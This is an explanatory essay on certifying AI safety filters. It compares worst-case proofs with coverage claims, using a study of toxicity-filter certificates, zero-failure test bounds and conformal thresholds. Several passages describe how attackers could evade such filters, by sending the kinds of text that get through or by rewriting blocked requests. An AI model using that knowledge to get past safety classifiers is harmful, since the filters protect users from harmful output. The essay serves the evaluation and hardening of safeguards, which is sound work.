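# Can probabilistic guarantees over learned clusters replace worst-case guarantees in AI safety certification?

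## What a worst-case guarantee and a coverage claim each say

A safety certificate is a claim, backed by a proof or test results, that a system behaves correctly under stated conditions. Engineers have long written such claims for aircraft software and nuclear reactor shutdown systems. Researchers now write them for AI systems, including the filters that companies place in front of language models. Such a filter is often a smaller model that scores each request for harmfulness and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. A harmful request that the filter lets through is called a miss.

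The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) distinguishes worst-case guarantees, which hold even in the most extreme case, from probabilistic guarantees, under which a property holds with a certain probability. Worst-case guarantees are hard to get for large models because the proof tools scale badly and need assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees are easier to get, but they rely on an assumption about which inputs the system will receive, and they can miss rare events.

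### A quantifier and a domain

A worst-case guarantee has this form:

> For all x in S, the system behaves correctly on x.

Here x is an input and S is a stated set of inputs. There are no exceptions, so one failing input inside S makes the claim false. A coverage claim has a different form:

> With confidence 1 − δ, the probability of failure for x drawn from D is at most ε.

D is the input distribution, the assumed frequency of each input (reliability engineers call it the operational profile). ε is the failure rate the claim allows, and the coverage is 1 − ε. If D describes harmful requests and ε is 0.1, the filter catches at least 90% of them, weighted by how often each request occurs. δ is the chance that the testing method produced a false bound. It isn't needed when someone calculates the probability of failure directly from a known D instead of estimating it from tests.

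Both claims have a quantifier ("all" or "most") and a domain (S or D). In most of the literature on robust neural networks, the dispute is over the quantifier. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), for instance, proposes training image classifiers to be robust to "most rather than to all perturbations" of a picture, because requiring robustness to all of them is overly conservative and reduces accuracy. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, contrasts two questions about small changes to an input. The worst-case question is whether any change within a given distance alters the output, and the probabilistic question is what proportion of random changes within that distance do so. Zhao thinks the proportion is more useful in benign settings, where keeping risk below some acceptable level is enough, and reserves the worst-case question for security.

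The domain gets less attention than the quantifier but matters at least as much. People can define it, as when they write down the ranges of speed and distance that a collision-avoidance system must handle, or an algorithm can learn it from examples. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) uses learned domains with both quantifiers. It draws boxes around a toxicity filter's internal representations of known toxic texts, then checks whether the filter is right at every point of each box. Separately, it fits a mixture of bell curves to the same representations and calculates how much of the mixture's probability lies on the correct side of the threshold. A guarantee over the boxes covers every point in them, but nobody wrote that set down in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover a toxic text whose representation falls outside every box.

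A worst-case guarantee is not automatically stronger than a coverage claim. Suppose a proof shows that a system behaves correctly on every input in a set S, and 2% of real inputs fall outside S. The proof then implies only that the system fails on at most 2% of real inputs. This is itself a coverage claim, and it depends on an accurate measurement of the 2%. A proof can be no better than its specification, which consists of the domain (here S) and a rule for what counts as correct behaviour on it.

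### Four sources of chance

The word "probability" in a certificate can refer to four different things, and published certificates mix them up easily.

**Which input arrives.** Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, consider deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, and whose outputs are each either correct or not. Such a program still has a failure probability, because inputs arrive with varying frequency and some trigger a bug. For a protective system that acts only when called on, engineers speak of the failure probability per demand, the chance that the system fails on one occasion when it is needed.

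**The model's own sampling.** Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any tricks to get around safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, that answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the chance of a harmful answer for one fixed prompt at a time, so even a tight bound doesn't cover any other prompt.

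In randomised smoothing, the certifier adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most frequent label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method a rigorous basis. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to the picture below a certain size, called the radius, can alter the result. Although the procedure is random, this is a worst-case guarantee, because it holds for any perturbation within the radius, "no matter its source" (*RRISE*, 2026). Zhao likewise warns that using random perturbations in a method does not make its result probabilistic.

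A bad system can pass a test by luck. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model which gives a harmful output to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving none on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test set. δ limits the chance that a lucky sample leads to a false bound, and the confidence level, 1 − δ, is how often the method gives a true bound over repeated use.

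Randomised smoothing combines the two kinds of claim. The certifier can't compute the winning label's margin exactly, so it estimates the margin from a sample, and the resulting guarantee holds "with 99.9% confidence, for all changes smaller than R". The 99.9% is the level of confidence in the sampling estimate, not the proportion of changes that are harmless.

### What a run of clean tests establishes

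Suppose a tester draws n independent inputs from D and sees no failures. Call the true failure probability p. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean run would be. The tester rules out every value of p that would have made the clean run less likely than δ. The borderline value solves (1 − p)^n = δ, and so the bound is:

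> p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives this derivation for small drug trials, with an example that shows how little a small sample can establish. In the example, a chemotherapy drug causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the doctors can say with 90% confidence that the true rate with the treatment is below 31%, but little more.

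For small p, the formula is close to −ln(δ)/n, which is about 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. So at 95% confidence, 3,000 tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000 (the exact minimum is 2,995 tests). Kaur calculates that a clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts supports a bound of 1 in 174. Ladkin and Littlewood apply the same arithmetic to safety software, where a claim of 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence and 46,000 at 99%. Making the claimed failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many tests, whereas moving from 95% to 99% confidence requires only about 50% more.

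Small differences in convention change the bound. Nazeri and colleagues split δ between an upper and a lower bound, which raises 3/n to about 3.7/n, so 3,000 clean tests would support a bound of roughly 1 in 800. Both conventions are valid, so two certificates with the same test count and the same "95%" may carry different bounds.

Careful writers disagree about what the confidence level means, or at least describe it loosely. Ladkin and Littlewood gloss 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the bound to false alarms from a detector of machine-written text, rejects that reading and states that the bound is neither a probability about this particular system nor a forecast of zero errors. Strictly, the second reading is right. Turning the test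 result into a probability that this system is safe also requires a judgement of how likely it was to be safe before the tests. And a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, which the clean run only barely rules out, would produce about three failures in the next 3,000 inputs.

When some tests fail, the same reasoning gives the Clopper-Pearson interval. After x failures in n tests, the upper bound is the value of p at which x or fewer failures would have probability δ. One failure in 3,000 tests moves the 95% bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630, and the tester would need about 4,740 tests in total, with no further failures, to get back to 1 in 1,000. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the interval to certify control policies learned by trial and error, and chooses it over the usual textbook formula because it is valid at any sample size. With zero failures, where safety testers most need a valid interval,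 the textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the tester had proved that the system never fails.

All of this arithmetic assumes that the tests are drawn independently from the distribution in the claim and that their number is fixed in advance. A tester who keeps going until the result looks good needs a different method. Tests are often not independent, because test authors write prompts in families, with many variations on one template. Kaur estimates that with 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, a test set's effective size is about 29% of its nominal size. By that rough estimate, 3,000 prompts count as fewer than 900 independent ones. Kaur counts a hundred attacks by one expert, each building on the one before, as a single trial.

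The tests also need a reliable oracle, meaning a way to decide whether an output was correct or harmful. Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect failure detection. For language models, Nazeri and colleagues allow the oracle to be a list of banned words, a human moderator or another model. The bound applies only to the failures that the oracle detects. If it misses half of all failures, the true failure rate may be twice the certified rate.

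Finally, the inputs in use must follow the same distribution as the inputs in testing, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two be identical, not just similar. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that one particular combination of inputs switches on. That combination never appears in the operating records. A new customer's inputs match the records except that they occasionally include it, and each time the software stops doing its job. The failure rate from the records therefore can't be used to predict the new customer's failure rate, even though the two distributions differ only at that one combination.

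### From a percentage to a number of misses

A coverage figure means little to the person running a system until it becomes a count. The conversion is simple:

> misses per day = requests per day × share that are harmful × (1 − coverage)

If a service receives ten million requests a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, it receives 100 harmful requests a day. A filter with 90% coverage lets through about ten of these a day, or 3,650 a year, provided that harmful requests in use resemble the sample the 90% is based on. If the claim is "at least 90%", the average is at most ten a day. With 99% coverage, about one a day gets through.

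The same filter looks much safer when its ten misses are divided by all ten million requests, which gives a failure rate of one in a million. That figure and the coverage figure are both correct, but coverage is measured over harmful requests only. The choice of denominator also affects testing. Twenty-nine tests on harmful requests with no misses are enough to support 90% coverage at 95% confidence. A tester who drew 3,000 requests from ordinary traffic would most likely not see a single harmful one, so a clean result would provide almost no evidence of how the filter treats them.

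A small chance of failure per query can become a large chance of at least one failure across a deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They define the aggregate risk as the chance of at least one bad output over n queries, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the chance that one query produces the behaviour. Angell and colleagues give the simplest case, in which a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produce an average of one harmful output a day. (The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.) If misses occur independently, the filter with ten expected misses a day would have a day with none about once in 22,000 days.

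These calculations depend mostly on the assumption that the test distribution resembles the real one. Kaur shows why with the example of a system that always fails on one kind of input. That kind almost never appears in the test distribution but makes up nearly all of the real one, so the system passes its tests and then fails nearly every time in use. Passing tests on one distribution therefore puts no limit on the failure rate under another, unless there is a separate reason to think the two are alike.

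Even with a perfect match, a count of ten misses a day doesn't show which requests get through. They could be scattered at random, or they could all be of one kind that the filter never catches, which is why some methods require coverage within each group as well as on average. The count also leaves out severity, since an insult and a usable recipe for a nerve agent each count as one miss. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) accounts for severity by using conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss over the worst few per cent of cases. It takes the least favourable value of this measure over every distribution with a given mean and spread, so the result doesn't depend on picking the one correct D. But someone still has to put a number on the loss, and for harmful text that number is hard to agree on.

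The count also does not account for attackers, who pick inputs to make the system fail instead of drawing them from D. Ladkin and Littlewood's hidden maintenance mode is a rare nuisance when customers trigger it by accident, but an insider who knew the combination could keep the software out of action almost continually.

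## A certificate for toxicity filters built on clusters of harmful text

Proving something about a content filter requires first specifying which texts count as harmful, and nobody has managed to write that set down. With an image classifier, a verifier can instead take one photograph and consider every image whose pixels differ from it by less than some tiny amount, because they all look the same to a person. This doesn't work for sentences, because changing one word can reverse the meaning, and two sentences with the same meaning may have no words in common. Kezins and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the harmful region among the filter's internal representations.

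### From text to the last layer

Each filter in the study consists of a language model with a small scoring layer on top. The language model reads a text and condenses it into a list of numbers, the representation. The list has 768 numbers in the smallest versions of BERT and GPT-2, two older models, and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. The scoring layer multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

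> z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here x is the representation, d is its length, w holds the weights, b is the constant and z is the raw score. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps the raw score to a final score between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks the text if the final score is above the threshold τ. A higher raw score always gives a higher final score, so the filter blocks the text exactly when the raw score is above ln(τ/(1 − τ)). Thresholds of 0.13, 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to raw scores of −1.90, 0 and 1.39.

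This leaves only a weighted sum to analyze. Proving something about a whole network requires tracking inputs through many layers of non-linear arithmetic, and the approximations that make this feasible add up until the bounds are too loose to be useful. Kezins and colleagues need no approximation, and they can check the sum in a single pass through the weights. However, their proof covers only what happens after the language model has processed the text.

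Kezins and colleagues used 10,000 records from the public collection *ToxiGen* as their known harmful texts. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built *ToxiGen* by prompting the language model GPT-3 to write toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. Kezins and colleagues trained all three filters on a different dataset, AEGIS 2.0, a general set of safety examples. They then ran the 10,000 records through each filter and kept the representations. Both of their constructions start from these 10,000 points.

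### Boxes and their worst corners

The first construction is a box. For each coordinate i, lᵢ and uᵢ are the lowest and highest values among the harmful examples. The box consists of every point whose coordinates all lie within those limits. It contains the examples and infinitely many other points, and the aim is to prove that the filter blocks all of them.

One calculation is enough for this. Each coordinate contributes its own term to the raw score, so the lowest possible total comes from making each term as low as possible. Where the weight is positive, that means taking the coordinate's lowest value, and where the weight is negative, its highest. These choices together pick out one corner of the box, with the raw score

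> z_min = Σ wᵢlᵢ (over all i with wᵢ ≥ 0) + Σ wᵢuᵢ (over all i with wᵢ < 0) + b

If σ(z_min) is above τ, the filter blocks every point in the box. If not, the corner is a counterexample. Kezins and colleagues report the outcome in logic solvers' terms. "SAT" means that a counterexample exists, and "UNSAT", the desired result for a safety certificate, means that none does.

A box can fail because of a low score at a corner where there is no example. Suppose the representation has two coordinates, with weights 2 and −1 and no constant, and there are two harmful examples, at (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both have a raw score of 2, well above a threshold of 0. The box around them runs from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 4 in the second. It fails because its worst corner, (1, 4), has a raw score of −2. A thin box tilted along the line between the two examples would pass, because every point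 on that line also scores 2.

Kezins and colleagues therefore rotate their boxes to follow the directions in which the examples vary most. They also try splitting the examples into clusters, with a separate box for each. The clustering algorithm finds dense groups of points, and the user sets the minimum group size, which is 25 points for Llama, 350 for GPT-2 and 500 for BERT.

### A mixture and its mass above the threshold

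The second construction does not seek a guarantee for every input. It describes the 10,000 points with a Gaussian mixture, as if each harmful text came from one of a few bell-shaped clouds. Cloud c has a weight π_c, which is its share of the total, a centre μ_c, and a covariance matrix Σ_c, which records how far the points spread in each direction and which coordinates vary together. The clouds are learned clusters, meaning that the fitting algorithm finds them and no person decides what kind of harm belongs in each.

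A weighted sum of jointly normal variables is itself normal. Each cloud therefore produces an ordinary bell curve of raw scores, with mean m_c = w·μ_c + b and standard deviation s_c = √(wᵀΣ_c w). The standard normal distribution function Φ gives the part of each curve that lies above the threshold, and the certificate is the weighted average of those parts:

> certificate = Σ_c π_c [1 − Φ((z_τ − m_c)/s_c)], with z_τ = ln(τ/(1 − τ))

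For example, two clusters might have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and mean raw scores of 2 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the threshold is 0, the filter catches 97.7% of the first cluster, whose mean is two standard deviations above the threshold, and 50% of the second, whose mean is exactly on it. The certificate is 0.7 × 0.977 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 83%. If a service receives 100 harmful requests a day, the filter misses about 17, 15 of them from the second cluster.

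The 83% also depends on the proportions 0.7 and 0.3. If harmful requests in actual use come in the opposite proportions, the same filter with the same threshold catches 64% of them and misses 36 a day. If an attacker works out which kind of text gets through and sends only that, the filter catches 50%. In a certificate fitted to ToxiGen, the proportions come from the design of the dataset. Hartvigsen and colleagues balanced it so that each of the 13 groups is the target of between 10,295 and 10,813 toxic statements. Real abuse is very unlikely to be spread so evenly.

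### What the three filters scored

No box passed. The single boxes failed for all three filters, and so did the sets of smaller boxes, at every threshold.

The mixture results depend on the threshold. Kezins and colleagues report results at two thresholds for each filter, both chosen using 100 harmful and 100 harmless ToxiGen records. The "optimal" threshold maximises the share of harmful records caught minus the share of harmless ones wrongly flagged. The stricter, "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score among the 100 harmful records, so it catches all of them. For Llama the two thresholds are the same. The record counts in the table follow from the paper's precision and recall figures.

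| Filter | Threshold | Harmful records caught (of 100) | Harmless records flagged (of 100) | Mixture certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, optimal | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2, stricter | 0.15 | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 80% |
| BERT, optimal | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT, stricter | 0.13 | 100 | 59 | 100% |

Kezins and colleagues read these results as evidence that good test scores and formal safety are different things. Llama scores a random harmful record above a random harmless one 99.4% of the time, compared with 95.6% for BERT and 82.3% for GPT-2. Yet Llama's harmful examples are the hardest to enclose, perhaps because the model spreads them over a wider part of its representation space. BERT also does well on the ordinary measures, but its certificate falls to 55% at the optimal threshold, which the paper calls a "coverage collapse".

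The paper makes a reasonable case for such a method. Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke failures, finds only the failures somebody thinks to look for. The paper's calculation requires no changes to a filter already in use, and anyone with the weights and the same examples can repeat it and get the same number. The whole study took about four hours of computing on graphics processors.

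The certificate alone is a poor guide for choosing a filter. It ranks GPT-2 first at the optimal thresholds, although GPT-2 is the worst of the three at telling harmful records from harmless ones. The formula has no term for false alarms, so a filter that blocks everything would get 100%. GPT-2 gets 90% with 25 false alarms per 100 harmless records, while Llama gets 80% with three. BERT rises from 55% to 100% by flagging 59 harmless records instead of six, but few operators would accept that many false alarms.

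### BERT's 100% and its single bell curve

At the stricter threshold of 0.13, BERT has a certificate of 1.00, yet it lets through at least one of the 10,000 harmful records used for the certificate, which has a score of 0.070. Both can be true because the certificate applies to the fitted mixture, not to the records themselves. The 1.00 must also be rounded, since a bell curve of any width has some of its area below any threshold. Anything from 99.5% upwards rounds to 1.00, which allows up to 50 misses per 10,000 harmful texts. Someone who read "100%" as "no misses" would mistake a coverage claim for a worst-case guarantee.

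BERT's mixture also has only one component, so this certificate involves no clusters. With a single component, the standard fitting method uses the average and covariance of the data. The bell curve of raw scores then has the same average and standard deviation as the 10,000 raw scores, and the certificate depends only on those two numbers.

The published figures nearly determine both the average and the standard deviation. Coverage of 55% at a raw threshold of −0.08 (equivalent to a final score of 0.48) means the average is about an eighth of a standard deviation above that threshold. For coverage to round to 100% at −1.90, the standard deviation can be at most about 0.75. The average harmful record therefore has a raw score near 0 and a final score near 0.5. The optimal threshold cuts the bell curve almost in half, so lowering it moves a large part of the curve to the other side, which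 explains the coverage collapse.

It doesn't account for the 86 harmful records out of 100 that BERT caught at the same threshold. An exact 95% interval around 86 in 100 runs from about 78% to 92%, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 31 points. Perhaps the 10,000 records are harder than the 100, or the scores don't follow a bell curve. A long tail of very low scores would pull down the average and widen the fitted curve, even if most records stayed above the threshold.

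There is reason to doubt the bell-curve assumption. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) examines a common method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which assumes that a classifier's internal features are normally distributed within each class. The study simulated the feature-vector lengths that this assumption implies and found that the real lengths were distributed differently. Even if the full feature space fits a normal distribution poorly, the raw score might fit one well, and the certificate uses only that score. A histogram of the 10,000 raw scores would show whether it does.

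### Llama's 80% and a perfect test

Llama caught all 100 harmful records but has a certificate of only 80%. Catching 100 out of 100 fresh records would support coverage of at least 97% at 95% confidence. But Kezins and colleagues set the threshold at the lowest score among these same harmful records, so Llama was certain to catch them all.

The 97% bound still holds if the threshold is exactly the lowest score. If the 100 records are independent draws from some source, the chance that more than a share ε of that source scores below the lowest of them is (1 − ε)^100, the same as for a clean test with a threshold fixed beforehand. So the evaluation records support at least 97% coverage of texts like themselves, while the mixture gives 80%, and the two figures can't both be right for the same kind of text.

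The mixture may well be at fault. A full covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from 10,000 records. For Llama, Kezins and colleagues therefore kept only the variance of each coordinate and left out the correlations within each cloud. They list this as a limitation and note that it may understate how widely the harmful representations spread. It can also overstate the spread. For example, if two coordinates each have a weight of 1 and a variance of 1, the simplified calculation gives their sum a variance of 2. The true variance is 3.8 if their correlation is 0.9, and 0.2 if it is −0.9. When a cloud's mean is above the threshold, understating the spread makes coverage look better than it is, while overstating it makes coverage look worse, which could be what happened with Llama's 80%.

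Simply counting how many of the 10,000 records score above the threshold would help to resolve the question for both filters. If the records are independent, the share above the threshold has a margin of error of about one percentage point, with no assumption about bell curves. If this share differs from the certificate's figure, the share is the better estimate, and if the two agree, the mixture has not improved the overall estimate. A mixture can still be useful for a breakdown by cluster, or for estimating how many texts lie beyond the lowest score in the data, but the second use relies on the tail of the curve, where a poor fit distorts the estimate most.

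The certificate also has no confidence level. The formula treats the fitted clusters as the true distribution of harmful text, although they are estimated from a sample. The estimate for a cluster with few records is less reliable than the total number of records suggests.

### A box that contains a known miss

The failure of every box, which the abstract presents as exposing "verifiable safety holes", is less informative than it sounds. A box of any size must fail if it contains a harmful record that the filter missed, and nobody needs to calculate z_min to know that. The lowest scores among the 10,000 harmful records were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all far below the thresholds, so a box drawn around all the records must fail for each model.

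Kezins and colleagues cite the low-scoring records as confirmation that the failures are real and not a product of empty corners like the one at (1, 4). The records do confirm that the filters miss some harmful text. They also make the box check redundant, because running the filter over the records finds the same failures and provides actual sentences as evidence. The failing corner is only a list of numbers, which Kezins and colleagues acknowledge cannot be turned back into text.

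The check would be more informative if it could either pass or fail. One could remove every record that the filter misses, draw boxes around the rest, and test whether those boxes pass. A pass would show that the filter has no failures anywhere in the space between the examples it catches, which no amount of testing on the records could show. The value of that result would depend on how many real harmful texts are in that space.

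Some of the "holes" may be correct decisions about badly labelled records, which makes every percentage in the table uncertain. In ToxiGen, a statement is labelled "toxic" if the prompt that produced it was toxic, whatever GPT-3 wrote. When Hartvigsen and colleagues showed people the statements generated from 62 toxic prompts, the readers judged 67.7% of them toxic. The figure was 40.3% for a second batch, generated with a method designed to fool a toxicity classifier, though that method supplied only about 5% of the dataset. One of the two misses that Kezins and colleagues print in full pairs a prompt full of insulting stereotypes about women with a reply about news articles from the Philadelphia area. Whether that exchange is harmful depends on whether the filter is meant to judge the prompt or the reply.

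### How much real text a region holds

A worst-case check over a learned region is only as good as the region. The best evidence for this comes from earlier work on the same kind of rotated box, by a group that included Luca Arnaboldi, who also co-wrote *Beyond Red-Teaming*. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to recognise either medical queries or questions such as "Are you a robot?", so that a chatbot can answer the latter honestly. For each way of drawing regions, they measured how many of the regions a verifier could prove correct and how many new sentences with a similar meaning fell inside them. They generated the new sentences with programs that added typing errors, dropped or reordered words, and in the medical case also rephrased whole sentences.

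With a tiny cube around each known sentence, the verifier proved 89% of the cubes for robot questions and 98% of those for medical queries. But only 2% of the reworded robot questions and 0.1% of the reworded medical queries fell inside any cube. Casadio and colleagues write that reporting only the share of cubes proved would give "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless results".

One large box around all the known sentences, trimmed to leave out sentences of the wrong kind, held 51% and 37% of the rewordings in the two tasks, but the verifier could not prove it for either. Splitting the sentences into 50 to 250 clusters, each with its own box, hardly helped, since the verifier proved at most 4% of those boxes. This setup is the closest match to the multiple boxes in *Beyond Red-Teaming*.

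The best compromise came from drawing each box around one sentence and several rewordings of it. For medical queries, the most precise verifier proved 62% of these boxes, and the boxes contained 29% of the new rewordings. For robot questions, it proved 12% of the boxes, and the boxes contained 48% of the new rewordings. The 29% and 48% are probably too high, because the test rewordings came partly from the same editing programs that had shaped the boxes. Questions that people phrase in their own words may fall inside the boxes less often.

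The mismatch between regions of numbers and sets of meaningful sentences, which Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap, also means that a region can contain sentences that don't belong there. They asked a language model to rephrase a message in which a user said they liked chatting to a human and asked whether the chatbot was one. The model produced a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. That question is no longer about being a robot, but its representation might still lie within the region. A proof that the network treats the whole region alike would then guarantee the wrong answer. For a toxicity filter, such a proof would guarantee that the filter always blocks certain harmless texts.

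The filter regions in *Beyond Red-Teaming* also contain little real text. For Llama, the single box contained 23% of the harmful texts, and using several boxes improved this recall only slightly.

Other ways of drawing the region may do better. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) found that verified regions around individual data points were too small to cover the images in a test set. It proposed defining the region by which neurons are active, and the resulting regions covered 84% of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Digits are a far easier case than toxic language, however, and any region built from a network's own internal states is affected by the network's mistakes. If a filter misreads a harmful text as harmless, the text's representation probably lies among the harmless ones, outside a region drawn around typical harmful examples, so the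 texts most likely to get past the filter are also the most likely to fall outside its certificate.

The proofs also cover only the final layer, which computes a weighted sum, whereas most of the ways a filter can fail involve the language model beneath it. Suppose an attacker rewrites a blocked request in an unusual style, and the language model gives the new version a quite different representation. The proof for the old region remains valid but doesn't apply to the new request. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that analyzing the whole network is still an open problem.

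They also state that a kind of harm absent from the examples gets no certificate, and they name weapons of mass destruction, privacy violations and self-harm. ToxiGen also lacks most openly abusive language. About 98% of its statements contain no slurs or swear words, because Hartvigsen and colleagues set out to collect the veiled hostility that existing filters missed. A 90% certificate fitted to ToxiGen therefore covers veiled hostility towards 13 groups and excludes most open abuse, even of those groups.

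## Coverage on average and coverage in each group

The mixture certificate for toxicity filters is a weighted average over clusters, so it can be high even when the filter misses most of one cluster. A deployer could ask for a separate figure for each cluster. Conformal prediction is the main statistical method for guarantees of this kind. It uses the scores of any existing model to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution.

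### Setting a threshold by rank

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains the method with the example of a doctor who wants to tell patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor trains a model on half of the past patients' records, then uses it to predict the outcomes of the other half. The size of each error is a calibration score. For 95% coverage with n calibration scores, the doctor sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. The range for a new patient is the model's prediction plus or minus that score.

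A content filter needs only a threshold, and the same procedure supplies one. The calibration scores are now the filter's scores on n harmful texts that played no part in its training. If α is the acceptable miss rate, then:

> threshold = the k-th lowest calibration score, where k = α(n + 1), rounded down

With 99 texts and an acceptable miss rate of 10%, k is 10, and the filter blocks everything that scores at or above the tenth-lowest of the 99 scores.

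The guarantee requires the new harmful text to be exchangeable with the calibration texts, which means that every ordering of these 100 texts is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Leaving ties aside, the new text's score is then equally likely to land at any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. The filter misses the text only if its score lands in one of the ten lowest positions, so the probability of a miss is 10%. A poor filter has the same miss rate as a good one but raises more false alarms.

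Kezins and colleagues set their stricter threshold at the lowest score among 100 harmful records, which is also a conformal threshold with k = 1. On average, it should miss 1 in 101 new texts from the same source.

*ConformalGuard* (2026) applies the method to detectors of phishing and toxic text, but limits false alarms instead of misses. If a security team receives 50,000 emails a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means reviewing about 500 legitimate ones. When the target was 1% and the test data resembled the calibration data, the conformal threshold kept the false-alarm rate within the target, while other ways of setting the threshold were off by about 1.2 percentage points on average. False alarms are easy to calibrate because harmless emails are plentiful. Calibrating misses requires harmful examples, and there may be only a handful for the rarest kinds of harm.

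### A cluster that vanishes into the average

Suppose a filter catches 95% of the harmful texts in every cluster, and one cluster contains 0.1% of all harmful texts. If the filter starts to miss every text in that cluster, its total coverage falls from 95% to 94.9%. A test on 10,000 harmful texts has a sampling error of about 0.2 points, so the change would be too small to detect. A service with 100 harmful requests a day would receive about 37 a year from this cluster, and the filter would miss all of them.

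Barber and colleagues make the same point about the doctor, whose ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but for none under 25. Large gaps between groups do occur in practice. In classification, conformal prediction returns a list of possible labels, and coverage is how often the list includes the correct one. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) reports average coverage of 89.8%, against a target of 90%, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Coverage was 99.2% for flamingos but only 50.8% for water jugs.

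Rare classes tend to have the lowest coverage. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) used photographs of 1,081 plant species, most of which had very few examples. When average coverage was 90%, 421 species had coverage below 50%. Most of the threatened species, which botanists particularly want to identify, are among the rare classes.

An average puts some limit on how bad the groups can be. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) derives such limits from Markov's and Cantelli's inequalities. Markov's inequality implies that if a filter misses 10% of harmful inputs overall, at most 20% of those inputs can have a miss rate of 50% or more. Cantelli's inequality also uses the variance of coverage across inputs, and it lowers the 20% to about 1.5% if the miss rates have a standard deviation of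 five percentage points. But in this example both inequalities still allow the filter to miss every input in a group that makes up 0.1% of the total, and neither helps identify that group.

### The price of a figure for each group

The simplest remedy is to divide the calibration texts into groups and set a separate threshold for each. This variant, called Mondrian conformal prediction, guarantees the target coverage within every group. The guarantee also holds whatever the groups' proportions, because a filter that catches at least 90% of each group catches at least 90% of any mixture of them. An attacker therefore can't push coverage below the target by switching between groups, but can still do so by finding weak spots within a group.

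However, each group now needs its own calibration data. If α(n + 1) is less than 1, k rounds down to zero and there is no finite threshold, so the filter can meet the guarantee only by blocking everything in the group. A finite threshold requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration texts per group, which is 999 for a target of 99.9%.

Reaching the minimum still leaves a lot to luck, because the conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples that the tester might have drawn. With ten calibration examples and a target of 90%, Ding and colleagues calculate a 10.7% chance that the group's actual coverage is below 80%. By the same formula, a tester with exactly 999 texts and a target of 99.9% has a 37% chance of ending up below the target. A tester who wants 95% confidence in the figure for one group needs about three times the minimum, according to the zero-failure bound:

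| Target coverage in the group | Texts needed for a finite conformal threshold | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence | Harmful texts to collect for those tests, if the group is 0.1% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 | 29,000 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 | 59,000 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 | 299,000 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 | 2,995,000 |

The 10,000 ToxiGen records in the toxicity study would include about ten from a cluster of this size. If the filter caught all ten, the tester could say with 95% confidence only that the filter misses no more than 26% of the cluster. Catching all 25 records in a cluster of the minimum size for Llama's boxes would lower that bound to 11%.

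The bounds get looser when a certificate lists many clusters. Among 100 bounds at 95% confidence, up to five could be false on average. To be 95% confident that all 100 are true, the tester can divide the 5% error allowance equally among them, but then ten clean examples from a cluster support an upper bound of 53% on its failure rate.

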